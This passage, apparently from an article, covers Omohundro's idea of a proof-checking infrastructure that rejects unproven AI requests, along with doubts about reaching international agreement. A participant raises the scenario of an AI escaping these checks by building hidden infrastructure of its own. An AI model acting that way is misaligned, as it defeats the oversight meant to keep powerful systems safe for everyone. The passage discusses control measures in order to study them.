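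Governments could require a gatekeeper for the most powerful systems. Omohundro notes that this would be simpler if dangerous AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which regulators could find. He worries that small models on ordinary devices may become capable enough to do harm, so he wants infrastructure that rejects any AI request that lacks a proof.

Another participant in the discussion objected that an AI could avoid these checks by building its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His designs for a stable outcome require all AI systems to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that to be the most dangerous. Requiring every AI system to use the same infrastructure would presumably take broad international agreement, and Ammann has become less hopeful that even a more limited agreement will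 come in time.
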